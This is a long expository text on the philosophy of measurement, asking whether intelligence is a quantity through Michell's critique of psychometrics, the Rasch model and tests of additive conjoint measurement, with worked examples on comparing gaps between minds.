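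People who compare minds on a line from mouse to superintelligence usually mean to compare more than test results. Darwin meant mental power, and Yudkowsky and Hofstadter were not arguing about the results of a particular test. They could appeal to another theory on Hand's list, the classical one, in which some attributes are quantities in their own right and measurement discovers how much of them a thing has. The gap between Einstein and the village idiot would then have a definite size even if every existing test only ranked them. On this view, the proof with 1, 4 and 10 shows that someone who has established only the order of three minds has no grounds for saying which gap is larger, but it doesn't affect whether a claim about the gaps is true. Using the classical theory, however, requires assuming that intelligence is a quantity, which is a hypothesis about the world that could be false.

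## Philosophical arguments over whether intelligence is a quantity

In 1901 the German mathematician Otto Hölder set out what an attribute must be like to count as a continuous quantity, the kind of attribute that physicists measure. His conditions concern magnitudes, such as particular lengths, and not the objects that have them. The Australian psychologist Joel Michell, who has spent decades arguing that psychologists ignore these conditions, lists seven of them in *History and Philosophy of Measurement* (2004). In plain terms:

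1. Any two magnitudes are equal, or one is greater than the other.
2. There is no smallest magnitude.
3. Any two magnitudes add up to a third.
4. A sum is greater than either of its parts.
5. If one magnitude is smaller than another, some magnitude makes up the difference.
6. When one adds three magnitudes, it doesn't matter which two one adds first.
7. However one divides all the magnitudes into a lower and an upper group, some magnitude marks the boundary.

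Two magnitudes add up to a third if the third consists entirely of those two, even if there is no way to add them by joining objects. Pouring together two cups of water at 20 degrees doesn't make water at 40 degrees, but a rise from 10 to 30 degrees still consists of a rise from 10 to 20 and a rise from 20 to 30.

If intelligence meets these conditions, every gap comparison is true or false, even if nobody can find out which. Condition 5 makes the gap between a human and a machine a magnitude, and condition 1 makes any two magnitudes comparable. Hölder also proved that the ratios of such magnitudes behave exactly like the positive real numbers, so "twice as intelligent" would make sense too. Gap comparisons don't require all of these conditions, though. Amounts of money in whole cents violate condition 2, because one cent is the smallest amount, but people can still compare two price rises.

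Being able to rank things doesn't show that they meet the conditions about adding, though many people have assumed it does. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall wrote in 1899 that he found it startling to suppose that the word "more" might not involve quantity, and the psychologist Edward Thorndike taught that whatever exists at all exists in some amount. Michell answers with examples of things that people readily rank, such as the rigour of arguments and the security of prisons. One prison may be more secure than another because it has a higher wall, and a third more secure still because nobody can bribe its guards. There is no obvious reason to think of a wall's height and guards' resistance to bribes as amounts of the same thing.

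Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, also tries to say how much order alone leaves out of quantity. Take four magnitudes of 3, 5, 6 and 8. Their order is enough to show that the ratio 8:3 is greater than 6:5, because its first term is larger and its second smaller. But it isn't enough to show whether 8:5 is greater than 6:3. Michell counts as many comparisons that order settles as comparisons it doesn't, and concludes that order is half of quantity. "Half" is loose, since there are infinitely many of both, but Michell is right that order leaves some comparisons of ratios open.

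### Binet's hierarchy

Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon, denied that it measured intelligence. Binet and Simon wrote that intellectual qualities are not "superposable", meaning that they cannot be laid on top of one another as lengths can. The scale gave "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", although they considered this equivalent to a measure for practical purposes. Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for American use, underlined the phrase about the hierarchy in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it.

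In *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, Michell (2012) proposes an answer to Terman's question. He thinks Binet had in mind an objection that the French mathematician Jules Tannery raised against Fechner's claim to measure sensations. Tannery argued that adding length to length gives more length, but as an object in one's hand gets hotter, the feeling of warmth turns into pain. Michell admits he has no direct evidence that Binet knew this argument, and a single phrase is weak evidence. However, Binet explicitly denied that he was measuring anything, and the idea Michell finds in that denial can be judged separately from whether Binet had it in mind.

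A *heterogeneous order* is an attribute whose degrees can be ranked but whose steps differ in kind. Michell's most detailed example is a scale of independence in old age, which covers twelve activities, including climbing stairs, bathing and dressing. Someone who can do everything another person can do, and one thing more, is more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs differs in kind from losing the ability to bathe, and Michell sees no common substance, "independence", that each loss reduces. He says the same of mathematics tests, because what a student must learn to get from easy problems to moderate ones differs from what she must learn to get from there to hard ones.

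Calling an order heterogeneous is a stronger claim than calling a scale ordinal, because it means that the steps between ranks have no sizes. Someone who ranks minerals by scratching them has only an ordinal scale of hardness, but the minerals may still differ by definite amounts that the scratch test can't measure.

### Does the step from ape to human have a size?

Michell takes another example from Kant that is close to the comparisons people make between minds. The concept of a human includes that of a primate, which includes that of a mammal, so the concepts form an order. But what sets humans apart from other primates differs in kind from what sets primates apart from other mammals. Neither difference includes the other, and Michell concludes that neither is larger and that they are not equal.

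The mental step from ape to human seems to fit this pattern. It brought language and cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones learned. The difference between a mouse's mind and an ape's is not a smaller gain in language. If intelligence were only a list of such capacities, there would be no answer to which gap is larger in Darwin's comparison of lamprey, ape and man, or in Chalmers's comparison of mouse, human and machine.

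But a difference in kind doesn't by itself rule out a common measure, as Michell's own example shows. Ice, water and steam differ in kind, even though their temperatures differ only in amount. Warming ice from −5 to 5°C melts it, while warming water by the same amount, from 45 to 55°C, causes no visible change. Language might likewise appear when some underlying quantity passes a threshold.

Michell answers that being liquid and having a certain temperature are separate properties, which is clear because different substances melt at different temperatures. Nobody has comparable evidence about minds. Such evidence would require a way to identify the underlying attribute apart from the capacities it is supposed to produce. So the example of water shows that the step from ape to human could have a size, but gives no reason to think it does.

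In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, Larroulet Philippi gives the fullest reply to Michell on this subject. He points out that one attribute can have many causes. One animal may be fitter because of longer legs and another because of better sight. A biologist can still compare the two advantages by a common effect, for instance how much each raises the chance of surviving a winter. One could compare language with a better memory in the same way, but only after agreeing on which effect matters.

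He also argues that Michell's definition would rule out ranking individuals by intelligence, as well as comparing the gaps between them. If an ability is just a set of capacities, then two students who acquire their capacities in different orders may each be able to do something the other can't, in which case neither ranks above the other. The problem is worse across species. Some birds remember where they hid thousands of seeds, which most people could not do, so under this definition humans would not rank above those birds.

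Larroulet Philippi's main objection is that many psychologists don't define abilities this way. They suppose that an ability is a hidden property that causes people to pass or fail test items. The capacities are then signs of the ability rather than parts of it, so their variety doesn't show that the ability is heterogeneous. This seems right, but anyone who posits a hidden property needs a theory of it. Michell complains that psychologists still define mathematical ability as whatever causes mathematical behaviour, and Larroulet Philippi agrees that most human attributes lack a detailed quantitative theory.

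Neither of them discusses the difficulty added by cumulative culture, which belongs to populations, while claims about intelligence gaps concern individual minds. An adult who does long division is using methods that took many generations to develop. If a small improvement in learning from others allowed knowledge to accumulate for thousands of years, the difference between what apes and humans can do would be enormous even though their minds differed only modestly at birth. Anyone measuring the gap between apes and humans has to say whether culturally inherited knowledge counts.

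### The charge of pathological science

A hidden quantity is a respectable hypothesis if someone tests it. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, divides the work of measurement into a scientific task, showing that the attribute is a quantity, and an instrumental task, building procedures to estimate its magnitudes. His complaint is that psychologists have done the second without the first. Since 2000 he has called psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, a pathological science. His argument runs roughly as follows:

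1. Psychometricians' theories, and their claim to measure, presuppose that mental attributes are quantities.
2. Whether an attribute is a quantity is an empirical question, since some attributes may have order and nothing more.
3. Psychometricians accept that mental attributes are quantities without seriously testing it.
4. They have adopted ideas that keep the question out of sight.
5. Scientists who accept an untested hypothesis, and fail to notice or admit that it is untested, are practising pathological science.

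Michell's main evidence for the fourth premise is that psychologists adopted Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to a rule. Under this definition, anyone who follows such a rule is measuring, even if the attribute isn't a quantity. Michell adds that the usual psychometrics curriculum leaves out Hölder. He attributes all this to psychologists' wish to look like physicists and to competition for research grants after the Second World War, but doesn't accuse them of deliberate deception.

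The statistician Cosma Shalizi agrees with Michell on the third premise. In a book review, he writes that measurement theory made the validity of mental measurement a scientific problem, and that one would expect psychologists to take it up, but this "has conspicuously not happened".

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is about psychometricians, so intelligence might still be a quantity. But the argument removes a common reason for confidence that it is, the belief that a century of IQ research must have settled the matter.

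Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, deny the third premise. They grant that it holds for classical test theory, which defines a person's true score as the average over an imaginary endless series of repeated tests, a definition that no result could contradict. But they defend item response models, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on a hidden attribute of the person and on properties of the item. Such a model, in its usual form, combines the hypothesis that the attribute is a quantity with others, such as that a single attribute lies behind all the answers and that the chance of a correct answer rises along a particular curve. Researchers test these hypotheses together against data and often reject the combination. They can't test the hypothesis of quantity by itself, but according to the Quine–Duhem thesis, that is true of any hypothesis.

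Borsboom and Mellenbergh also warn that a failed test of the axioms does not prove that intelligence is not a quantity. Suppose a badly written item leads the cleverest people to think of a more complicated answer than the one the tester wants. The item could then be harder than another for them but easier for everyone else. Ability and difficulty would then no longer combine by simple addition, even if intelligence were a quantity.

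In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), Michell replies that a researcher who trusts a model's other assumptions can blame its failure on the hypothesis of quantity, but he questions whether psychometricians ever do. He looked through six textbooks and found that none mentioned the hypothesis as a possible reason for a model's failure. He adds that test makers usually discard the items that fit badly, so a good fit is partly a result of that selection. Six textbooks are a small sample, but Borsboom and Mellenbergh offer no example of a psychometrician who gave up the hypothesis because a model failed. They show that the models could be used to refute it, but this leaves Michell's complaint about how people use the models largely unanswered.

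### Distances that come from error

Michell's more serious objection is that these models get their distances from an assumption about the errors that make people sometimes fail easy items and pass hard ones. If only ability affected the answers, a correct answer would show only that the person's ability was at least equal to the item's difficulty, which is information about order.

Which of two gaps in ability is larger can depend on the assumed distribution of errors, even when people's chances of success stay the same. Suppose three people have a 50%, a 90% and a 99% chance of solving the same problem. If the errors follow a normal curve, their abilities are 0, 1.28 and 2.33, and the gap between the first two people is larger (1.28 against 1.05). If the errors follow a logistic curve, their abilities are 0, 2.20 and 4.60, and the gap between the last two is larger (2.40 against 2.20).

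Michell argues that this leads to a paradox. If testers could remove all error, they would lose the distances and keep only the order, whereas in other sciences controlling error better improves measurement. He compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through a haze and finds them gone when the haze clears.

The comparison is a little unfair, because noise can carry information about distance. Imagine a balance that shows only whether an object is heavier than 5 grams. On a perfectly still table, it sorts objects into two groups. If the table shakes, the balance will sometimes be wrong, and how often it tips to "heavier" depends on how far the object's weight is from 5 grams. But the physicist can use that frequency to estimate the weight only because she knows, in grams, how strongly the shaking affects the balance. Testers have no independent knowledge of their errors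 in units of ability, and this part of Michell's objection has not been answered.

### Von Kries and the Rasch model

*Measurement and Mind* (2024) makes a related argument, starting from Kant's distinction between extensive and intensive magnitudes. People grasp extensive magnitudes, such as length, by putting parts together, while intensive magnitudes, such as the strength of a sensation, have a degree but no parts to lay side by side. In 1882 the German physiologist Johannes von Kries used a similar idea against Fechner's equal steps of sensation. He thought that Fechner had equated a mental state with the number assigned to it, and that calling one pain ten times as strong as another made no more sense than asking what length is equal to a second.

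The 2024 paper applies the objection to the Rasch model, an item response model in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty. The model assigns a number, θ, to a mental attribute, Ψ. A proof shows that the values of θ form an interval scale, but it concerns only the numbers. If Ψ has only an order, θ can still represent that order, but the distances between values of θ represent nothing about Ψ. The paper therefore recommends reading Rasch values as ordinal statements about the mind.

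The measurement theorist Johann Pfanzagl gave a medical example. Doctors once judged the intensity of a disease process by the height of the sediment that formed in a tube of treated blood serum. Suppose one drug lowers the sediment from 75 to 60 millimetres and another lowers it from 65 to 55. The first drop is larger, and millimetres are a sound unit of length, but it doesn't follow that the first drug is more effective. The sediment is higher when the disease is more intense, but equal differences in height need not correspond to equal differences in intensity. Measuring after a different waiting time would stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

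The paper also reports a simulation of 1,000 people answering ten items. At first they answered without error, each passing every item up to a certain difficulty and failing the rest. The researchers then mixed in random answers, 5% at a time. With up to about 35% random answers, a standard statistical test rejected the Rasch model. From about 65% upward, the model appeared to fit perfectly, although the reliability of the test scores had been falling all along.

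Pure coin tossing fits the Rasch model exactly, because it is a case in which everyone has the same ability and every item has the same difficulty. The simulated abilities were drawn from a normal distribution, so there were distances between them, even though the error-free answers preserved only their order. The simulation is good evidence that a well-fitting Rasch model doesn't prove that an attribute is a quantity, but it doesn't show that mental attributes aren't quantities. The advice to read θ as ordinal is best taken as caution about what researchers have established.

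Von Kries wanted to rule out mental quantities altogether, arguing that nobody can conceive of them. Larroulet Philippi replies that Fechner evidently did conceive of them. Hofstadter and Yudkowsky also conceived of distances between minds.

### Are the numbers in the world?

Michell also rejects representational measurement theory, the source of the theorems about scale types. In *Representational measurement theory: Is its number up?* (2021), he traces the theory to nineteenth-century mathematicians who wanted their subject to be independent of its uses in science. If numbers are separate from the world, measurement has to be a way of coding the world in numbers. Michell says Stevens took up this idea half a century later to certify psychology as a quantitative science.

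Michell's logical objection, which he had already stated in 2004, starts from the theory's requirement that the things measured have the same structure as the numbers. He holds that numbers are nothing more than their structure. So if lengths have that structure, the numbers are already there among the lengths, and nobody needs to assign them. On his view, a real number is a ratio between two magnitudes, such as the ratio of a table's length to a metre, and measuring means discovering that ratio.

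*The Conventionality of Real Valued Quantities* replies to this kind of reasoning with proofs about when the same physical structure can be represented by the real numbers and when by the rational numbers (fractions). For a certain class of quantities, the choice between them is partly a convention, so a successful representation in the real numbers doesn't show that the world itself contains real numbers.

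Rizza (2025) defends the theory on different grounds. He argues that its critics have mostly looked at the early programme of Suppes and Zinnes, which only mapped things into one fixed system of numbers, and that measurement theorists have developed much richer mathematics since 1971. Michell's own position also has old problems. In *Bertrand Russell's 1897 critique of the traditional theory of measurement*, Michell (1997) recounts that Russell asked how magnitudes could add up if they have no parts. This question is awkward for intelligence because it is hard to say what a part of a degree of intelligence would be.

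For gap claims, not much depends on who wins, because order alone leaves the gaps open whether scientists discover numbers or assign them.

### General intelligence as an index

Borsboom and Mellenbergh treat general intelligence as something in people that helps explain their test scores. Other psychologists, including Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, regard it as a summary of how well someone does across mental tests. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, perhaps because the tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, with no single process common to all of them. General intelligence would then be like a consumer price index, which rises when bread prices rise but doesn't cause them to rise. Michell notes that nobody knows whether any general property of people's thinking contributes to their performance on all intellectual tasks.

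The index view makes claims about intelligence gaps easy to define, but those claims depend on how much weight each ability gets, even if each ability has a proper interval scale.

| | Chimpanzee | Human | Machine | Lower gap | Upper gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability A | 1 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Ability B | 1 | 3 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Index with equal weights | 1 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Index with A counted three times | 1 | 6 | 9.5 | 5 | 3.5 |

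With equal weights, the machine is further above the human than the human is above the chimpanzee. If A counts three times as much as B, the gap between the human and the chimpanzee is the larger one. The two gaps are equal when A gets 60% of the weight. Someone who believes in a single underlying cause can say that one set of weights estimates it better than another. On the index view, no set of weights is more accurate than another, so the weights have to be chosen to suit a purpose.

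Statisticians compile a price index for a purpose and take its weights from what households buy. Psychologists can take theirs from the way test scores vary together among people, but those weights describe differences between humans, and there is no reason they should suit chimpanzees or machines. One gap is larger than another under any choice of positive weights only when it is larger on every ability in the index. Even then, the comparison assumes that the gaps in each ability have sizes, which Michell denies.

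### What successful prediction could establish

Some psychometricians defend their scales as useful. Michell quotes one of them, Susan Embretson, who concedes that psychological attributes have "no natural metric" but points out that, when the Rasch model fits, equal intervals between people correspond to equal differences in their log-odds of solving any of the items. This is a good definition of equal gaps for predicting success on those items, but Michell is right to object that usefulness doesn't make the attribute a quantity.

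The best-known practical successes of mental tests also do not show whether intelligence is a quantity. Binet was content with a classification because it did what schools needed, and Michell agrees that most decisions based on test scores use only their order. A university that admits the 500 applicants with the highest scores would admit the same people if it squared every score first. A test can therefore be excellent at picking out students who will do well without supporting the claim that equal differences in score are equal differences in intelligence.

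Successful predictions that depend on the sizes of differences would support the claim that intelligence is a quantity. Larroulet Philippi describes quantification as a long-term bet, with the history of temperature as the model. Scientists suppose that an attribute is a quantity, build theories that relate it to other quantities, and gain or lose confidence as the predictions succeed or fail. Suppose many simple laws used the same scale of ability, such as laws about how fast people learn and how much practice they need. Taking the logarithm of the scores would complicate all of those laws, so researchers would have a reason to prefer the original spacing. Larroulet Philippi thinks psychologists can use this defence only if they are trying to find such laws, and reports that many authors doubt that they are. For a scale that runs from mice to superintelligent machines, the laws would also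 have to hold across species and for minds that nobody has yet been able to study.

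## Tests of whether mental test data have the structure of a quantity

Psychologists can test whether ability is a quantity without first having laws of learning. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published *additive conjoint measurement*, a method that can recover the spacing of an attribute from order alone when two factors combine to produce one effect. On a mental test, the factors are a person's ability and an item's easiness, and the effect is the chance of a correct answer. A difference in ability can then be measured by the difference in easiness that offsets it, and vice versa.

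### How the order of results can reveal spacing

Suppose three people have these chances of solving three puzzles:

| | Hard puzzle (x) | Medium puzzle (y) | Easy puzzle (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (a) | 20% | 40% | 58% |
| Ben (b) | 35% | 60% | 80% |
| Cora (c) | 55% | 70% | 90% |

Subtracting percentages does not consistently show whether Ben exceeds Ann by more than Cora exceeds Ben. The gap between Ann and Ben is 15 points on the hard puzzle and the gap between Ben and Cora is 20, but on the medium puzzle the gaps are 20 and 10.

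Luce and Tukey's method compares both gaps with the effect of switching from the medium puzzle to the easy one. Ann does worse on the easy puzzle than Ben does on the medium one (58% against 60%), so the switch doesn't quite make up for the gap between them. Ben does better on the easy puzzle than Cora does on the medium one (80% against 70%), so the switch more than makes up for their gap. The gap between Ann and Ben is therefore larger. This conclusion depends only on the order of the percentages, so squaring them all would not change it.

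The argument assumes that each person has an ability f and each item an easiness g, such that a higher sum f + g always goes with a higher chance of success. Two axioms make this assumption testable. The notation (a, x) ≥ (b, y) means that person a does at least as well on item x as person b does on item y.

*Single cancellation*, also called independence, requires that if one person does at least as well as another on one item, she does at least as well on every item. Likewise, if one item is at least as easy as another for one person, it must be at least as easy for everyone.

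*Double cancellation* is more demanding:

if (a, y) ≥ (b, x) and (b, z) ≥ (c, y), then (a, z) ≥ (c, x).

It follows from additivity in two lines. The two conditions say that

f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x)

f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y)

Add them, and f(b) and g(y) appear on both sides. Cancelling them leaves f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x), which is the conclusion.

In the table, Ann's 40% on the medium puzzle is higher than Ben's 35% on the hard one, and Ben's 80% on the easy puzzle is higher than Cora's 70% on the medium one. Ann must therefore do at least as well on the easy puzzle as Cora does on the hard one, and she does, by 58% to 55%. If Ann, Ben and Cora are given scores of 0, 4 and 6, and the hard, medium and easy puzzles are given scores of 0, 5 and 8, adding each person's score to each puzzle's score reproduces the order of all nine percentages.

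Now lower one of Ann's results from 58% to 50%:

| | Hard puzzle (x) | Medium puzzle (y) | Easy puzzle (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (a) | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Ben (b) | 35% | 60% | 80% |
| Cora (c) | 55% | 70% | 90% |

The puzzles still have the same order of difficulty for everyone, and Ann, Ben and Cora still come in the same order on every puzzle, so single cancellation holds. But Ann's 50% is now below Cora's 55%, which violates double cancellation. No scores for people and puzzles can be added together to produce this order, so there is no longer a basis for comparing gaps.

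Luce and Tukey proved that if a table satisfies these axioms and two more technical ones, abilities and difficulties both have interval scales with a common unit. The technical axioms roughly require that a change in one factor can always exactly offset a change in the other, and that no difference is infinitely larger than another. As with rankings of differences, a finite table needs further conditions, because it can pass single and double cancellation and still not be additive. Testers therefore also have to check longer chains of inequalities, such as triple cancellation.

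### The Rasch model as conjoint measurement

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch published his test model in 1960, four years before Luce and Tukey's paper. It says that

ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ − b,

where P is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The left side is the log-odds. Someone whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and someone one unit above it has a 73% chance.

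Log-odds rise whenever chances do, so the model orders the cells of a table by θ − b. If the model is true, the chances satisfy every cancellation axiom. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, therefore called it a practical, probabilistic form of Luce and Tukey's theory. But fitting the data is a weaker condition than being true. Borsboom and Zand Scholten (2008), in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics*, defended the model against the psychometrician Andrew Kyngdon but granted that fitting it doesn't automatically yield a conjoint measurement.

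One obstacle to testing the axioms is that nobody can observe a person's chance of solving an item. A tester can't give Ann the same puzzle a hundred times, because she would remember it. Perline and colleagues instead grouped people by their number of correct answers and used each group's success rate on each item. They note that only the Rasch model justifies this grouping, because the number of correct answers contains everything the test reveals about a person's ability only under that model. The usual test of the axioms therefore relies on an assumption of the model it is meant to examine.

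Even a true Rasch model leaves open what counts as a difference in ability. Take exponentials of both parameters, so that A = e^θ and D = e^b. The model becomes

P / (1 − P) = A / D,

which predicts exactly the same answers. Abilities of 0, 2 and 3 become 1, 7.4 and 20.1. The lower gap was twice the upper one (2 against 1), but now it is about half the upper one (6.4 against 12.7). As with rods joined end to end or at right angles, the data can't say which version is right. They do settle how the gaps compare when one measures each by the change in item difficulty that offsets it. On that definition the lower gap is larger in both versions, because what was a larger difference in θ is a larger ratio in A.

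Data can, however, help in choosing the link function, the curve that turns θ − b into an expected score. In the earlier example, three people have a 50%, a 90% and a 99% chance of solving a problem, and the lower gap is larger than the upper one on a normal curve but smaller on a logistic curve. If the first person solves a second, easier problem 90% of the time, the change of problem equals the lower gap. The lower gap is then the larger one if the second person solves the easier problem more than 99% of the time, and the smaller one if she solves it less often. The normal curve predicts 99.5% and the logistic curve 98.8%.

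Michell was right that one problem gives no distances without an assumption about error. Two problems can, and he allows for this by making an exception where the cancellation conditions hold. In practice, the difference is hard to detect because it is so small. If the logistic curve were right, telling 98.8% from 99% would take about ten thousand answers from equally able people.

### The Rasch paradox

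These comparisons depend entirely on people sometimes failing items below their level and passing items above it. If people became more consistent, k would increase in the log-odds of success, k(θ − b), where θ is a person's ability and b is an item's difficulty. At k = 1, someone one unit above an item succeeds 73% of the time and someone two units above it 88%. At k = 5, the figures are 99.3% and 99.995%. In the limit, every success rate in the table is 0% or 100%. The table then shows only which items each person can solve, which gives a ranking but no distances.

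Michell raised this objection, known as the Rasch paradox, against such models. The psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma replied in 2012 that there is no paradox, because error-free answers sort people into intervals between one item's difficulty and the next and discard information about where in the interval each person stands. Heene (2013), in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, objected that such information can be lost only if the attribute has intervals with sizes, which is the point in dispute. Michell (2014) also defended the paradox in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*.

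Heene's argument is stronger than Sijtsma's, though it doesn't follow that abilities lack distances. Sijtsma correctly describes what would happen to a continuous attribute, but he gives no evidence that ability is continuous.

William Fisher defended the role of error by suggesting that randomness in test answers works like noise in a nerve cell. A moderate amount of noise can help the cell detect a signal too weak to trigger it alone, because the noise occasionally pushes the signal over the threshold. Heene calls this comparison far-fetched, because nobody has shown that noise in nerve cells explains why a person gets a particular question wrong.

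Researchers can avoid the paradox by choosing an effect that doesn't consist of errors, such as the time people take. They can also manipulate both factors themselves. In 1993 Stankov and Cregan did something like this with letter-series puzzles, varying the load on working memory and the time available. Their results supported the axioms, but according to Wikipedia's article on conjoint measurement, they used tables of only three rows by three columns and statistics that didn't account for the order restrictions the axioms impose.

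### What the tests have found

Perline and colleagues analysed two data sets. The first came from the United States parole board, which scored 490 released prisoners on nine yes-or-no items, such as having no history of hard drug use or never having had parole revoked. The "ability" was a tendency to complete parole without trouble. The second came from an intelligence test that Rasch had used, taken by 1,094 Danish military recruits. Rasch had pooled its 16 items into seven groups.

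For each data set, Perline and colleagues checked every possible table of three score groups by three items. They counted a table as testable if both conditions of double cancellation held, and as a violation if the conclusion then failed. The figures below leave out the version of the axiom that passes almost automatically when single cancellation holds. For comparison, they cite an earlier study of how loudness combines across the two ears.

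| Data | Testable tables | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole items | 2,916 | 690 | 24% |
| Danish intelligence test | 5,586 | 625 | 11% |
| Loudness in two ears | | | 0.2% to 2.6% |

They concluded that the Danish data fit an additive model well and the parole data did not. Their conclusion about the Danish data is generous, since the violation rate on the intelligence test was more than four times the highest rate for loudness.

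The parole data also show that the usual checks can miss problems. The overall fit statistic for the Rasch model should be about 1 and was 0.91, which Perline and colleagues describe as too good a fit, yet nearly a quarter of the cancellation tests failed. A more specific check did show that the difficulty of six of the nine items shifted between score groups.

Perline and colleagues also ran a program that searches for the curve that makes a table most nearly additive, without assuming that the curve is logistic. On the Danish data, the resulting abilities correlated at 0.990 with Rasch's. This is encouraging, because the program could have produced a quite different spacing. But two scales can correlate highly and still have very different gaps. The numbers from 1 to 13 correlate at 0.97 with their squares, although the gaps between the squares grow from 3 to 25.

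Raw counts of violations also include some that arise by chance along with real failures. In one violation from the Danish data, recruits with three correct answers in total solved 6% of items 5 and 6, while those with four correct solved 4% of items 7 to 9. Recruits with four correct solved 84% of items 3 and 4, while those with eight correct solved 79% of items 5 and 6. Double cancellation then requires that recruits with three correct answers solve items 3 and 4 at least as often as those with eight correct solve items 7 to 9, but the rates were 48% and 62%. The gap is large, but only 49 recruits had three correct answers. If they had given three fewer correct answers to items 5 and 6, their 6% would have fallen below the 4% it was compared with, and there would have been no violation.

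In 2001, George Karabatsos introduced a method that accounts for such luck. It finds the range of success rates compatible with both the axioms and the number of people in each group, and counts a violation only when the observed rate falls outside that range. Karabatsos (2004) used a related framework to test 16 axioms of choice and measurement, including double cancellation. *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (Karabatsos, 2017) extended the approach to the whole hierarchy of cancellation axioms at once.

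In 2011, Kyngdon applied Karabatsos's 2001 method to reading items ordered by the Lexile scale, a commercial measure of how hard a text is to read. The axioms held only after he put the items in an order that contradicted the difficulties the scale assigned them. This counts against the Lexile spacing of those items, though some other spacing might have passed the test.

Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, found that Karabatsos's original method was stricter than the axioms require, and corrected it. He applied the corrected method to a reading assessment designed to have equal intervals. He compared the rate of violations with the rate in artificial data from a Rasch model, since even data with perfect intervals produce some violations by chance. His free software package, *ConjointChecks*, runs these checks.

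The newest work is about how many people such a test needs. Domingue's simulations had used 45 items and 15,000 people, far more than most psychologists can recruit. In *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, Student and Read (2025) simulated tests that departed from the Rasch model. The method couldn't detect the departures reliably with 250 people, but it did so quite consistently with 1,000. They also replaced Domingue's single benchmark with a distribution of violation rates from simulated Rasch data, because a rate such as 8.5% can't be interpreted without knowing what chance would produce. By their standard, the parole sample was small and the Danish one about large enough.

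The evidence on intelligence is limited. The Danish test came fairly close to additivity, but the method ignored chance, and the reading items failed in their official order. Heene notes that psychologists who study risky choices treat failed axioms as a reason to build better theories, whereas test makers rarely report failures. He suggests that abilities may not be quantities. The results so far are consistent with that, but also with abilities being quantities that badly chosen items obscure.

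### What a pass would establish

If a large test passed with no more violations than chance predicts, its users could compare gaps as in the table for Ann, Ben and Cora. They could say that one person leads another by more than a third leads a fourth, meaning that it takes a larger change in difficulty to cancel the lead. This would be an interval scale of success on those items, within the range of people tested. Such a scale would be useful for human test scores because it would rule out taking logarithms, as long as differences in ability keep that meaning.

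A positive result would not show that the attribute is intelligence, or that the spacing continues beyond the items. The selection of items also matters. Kyngdon complained in 2011 that most psychologists who applied conjoint measurement built tests highly biased towards a positive result. They collected data first and checked the axioms afterwards, when they should have designed the experiment around the axioms.

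Michell adds that data can look quantitative without a quantity behind them. In 1994 he wrote attitude statements whose meanings implied an order but no distances between them, and people's responses fitted Clyde Coombs's unfolding theory, another measurement model, almost perfectly. Other researchers repeated the result twice. The test didn't use ability items, but it shows that a good fit can come from order alone. Michell therefore wants cancellation tests that data with only an order couldn't pass. He says psychologists have found such tests for double and triple cancellation, but not for the longer conditions.

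Using the Rasch model where it doesn't hold can make gaps between weak performers look too small relative to gaps between strong ones. *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2012), the dissertation behind Domingue's later article, found that with certain kinds of data the model compresses estimates at the lower end of the scale. The distortions were small in his simulations of schools and teaching programmes, but those simulations covered only the ordinary human range.

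### Trendler's objection

The psychologist Günter Trendler argued in 2009 that mental attributes are not measurable, because psychologists can't control the factors involved and so can't test the axioms in any meaningful way. Measurement in physics, he said, became possible only when experimenters learned to manipulate one factor while holding everything else constant. Someone studying electric current can swap one wire for another and leave the rest of the circuit alone, but nobody can raise a person's ability by a chosen amount and keep it there without also changing her mood, her attention or what she remembers from the last attempt.

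Markus and Borsboom (2012), in *The cat came back*, replied that Trendler seems to confuse what must be true for measurement with what researchers must know. Two people may have exactly equal abilities even if no experimenter can verify it. That answers the claim that measurement is impossible in principle, but researchers who want to measure an ability still need to find out whether such equalities hold.

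In *Farewell to Conjoint Measurement* (2011), posted to an online discussion group, Trendler also argues that passing the axioms doesn't yet measure anything. One also needs a *standard sequence*, a series of equally spaced steps like the marks on a ruler. In the puzzle example, one would look for a person who does exactly as well on the medium puzzle as Ann does on the easy one, then for another who does as well on the medium puzzle as that person does on the easy one, and so on. Each would stand one equal step above the last. Trendler says the axioms won't help if psychologists can't build such a sequence, and wouldn't be needed if they could, because they could then look for constant numerical laws directly, as physicists do.

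Kyngdon answered that physicists derive new quantities from ones they already measure, such as length and mass, and that psychology has no such quantities from which to derive abilities. Trendler replied that one method's failure doesn't make the other useful. He is right about the logic, but his own argument goes too far, because a claim about which of two gaps is larger doesn't require a unit of measurement. In the first table, three people and two puzzles were enough to support such a claim.

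In 2019 he returned to the subject in *Conjoint measurement undone*, and the journal printed two replies. In one of them, *Conjoint measurement underdone*, Michell (2019) wrote that conjoint measurement presupposes a series of equal magnitudes in the attribute but does not require anyone to have constructed a standard sequence. Michell is a stern critic of mental measurement, but he holds that conjoint measurement can test whether psychological attributes are quantities, and objects only that his colleagues don't use it to do so.

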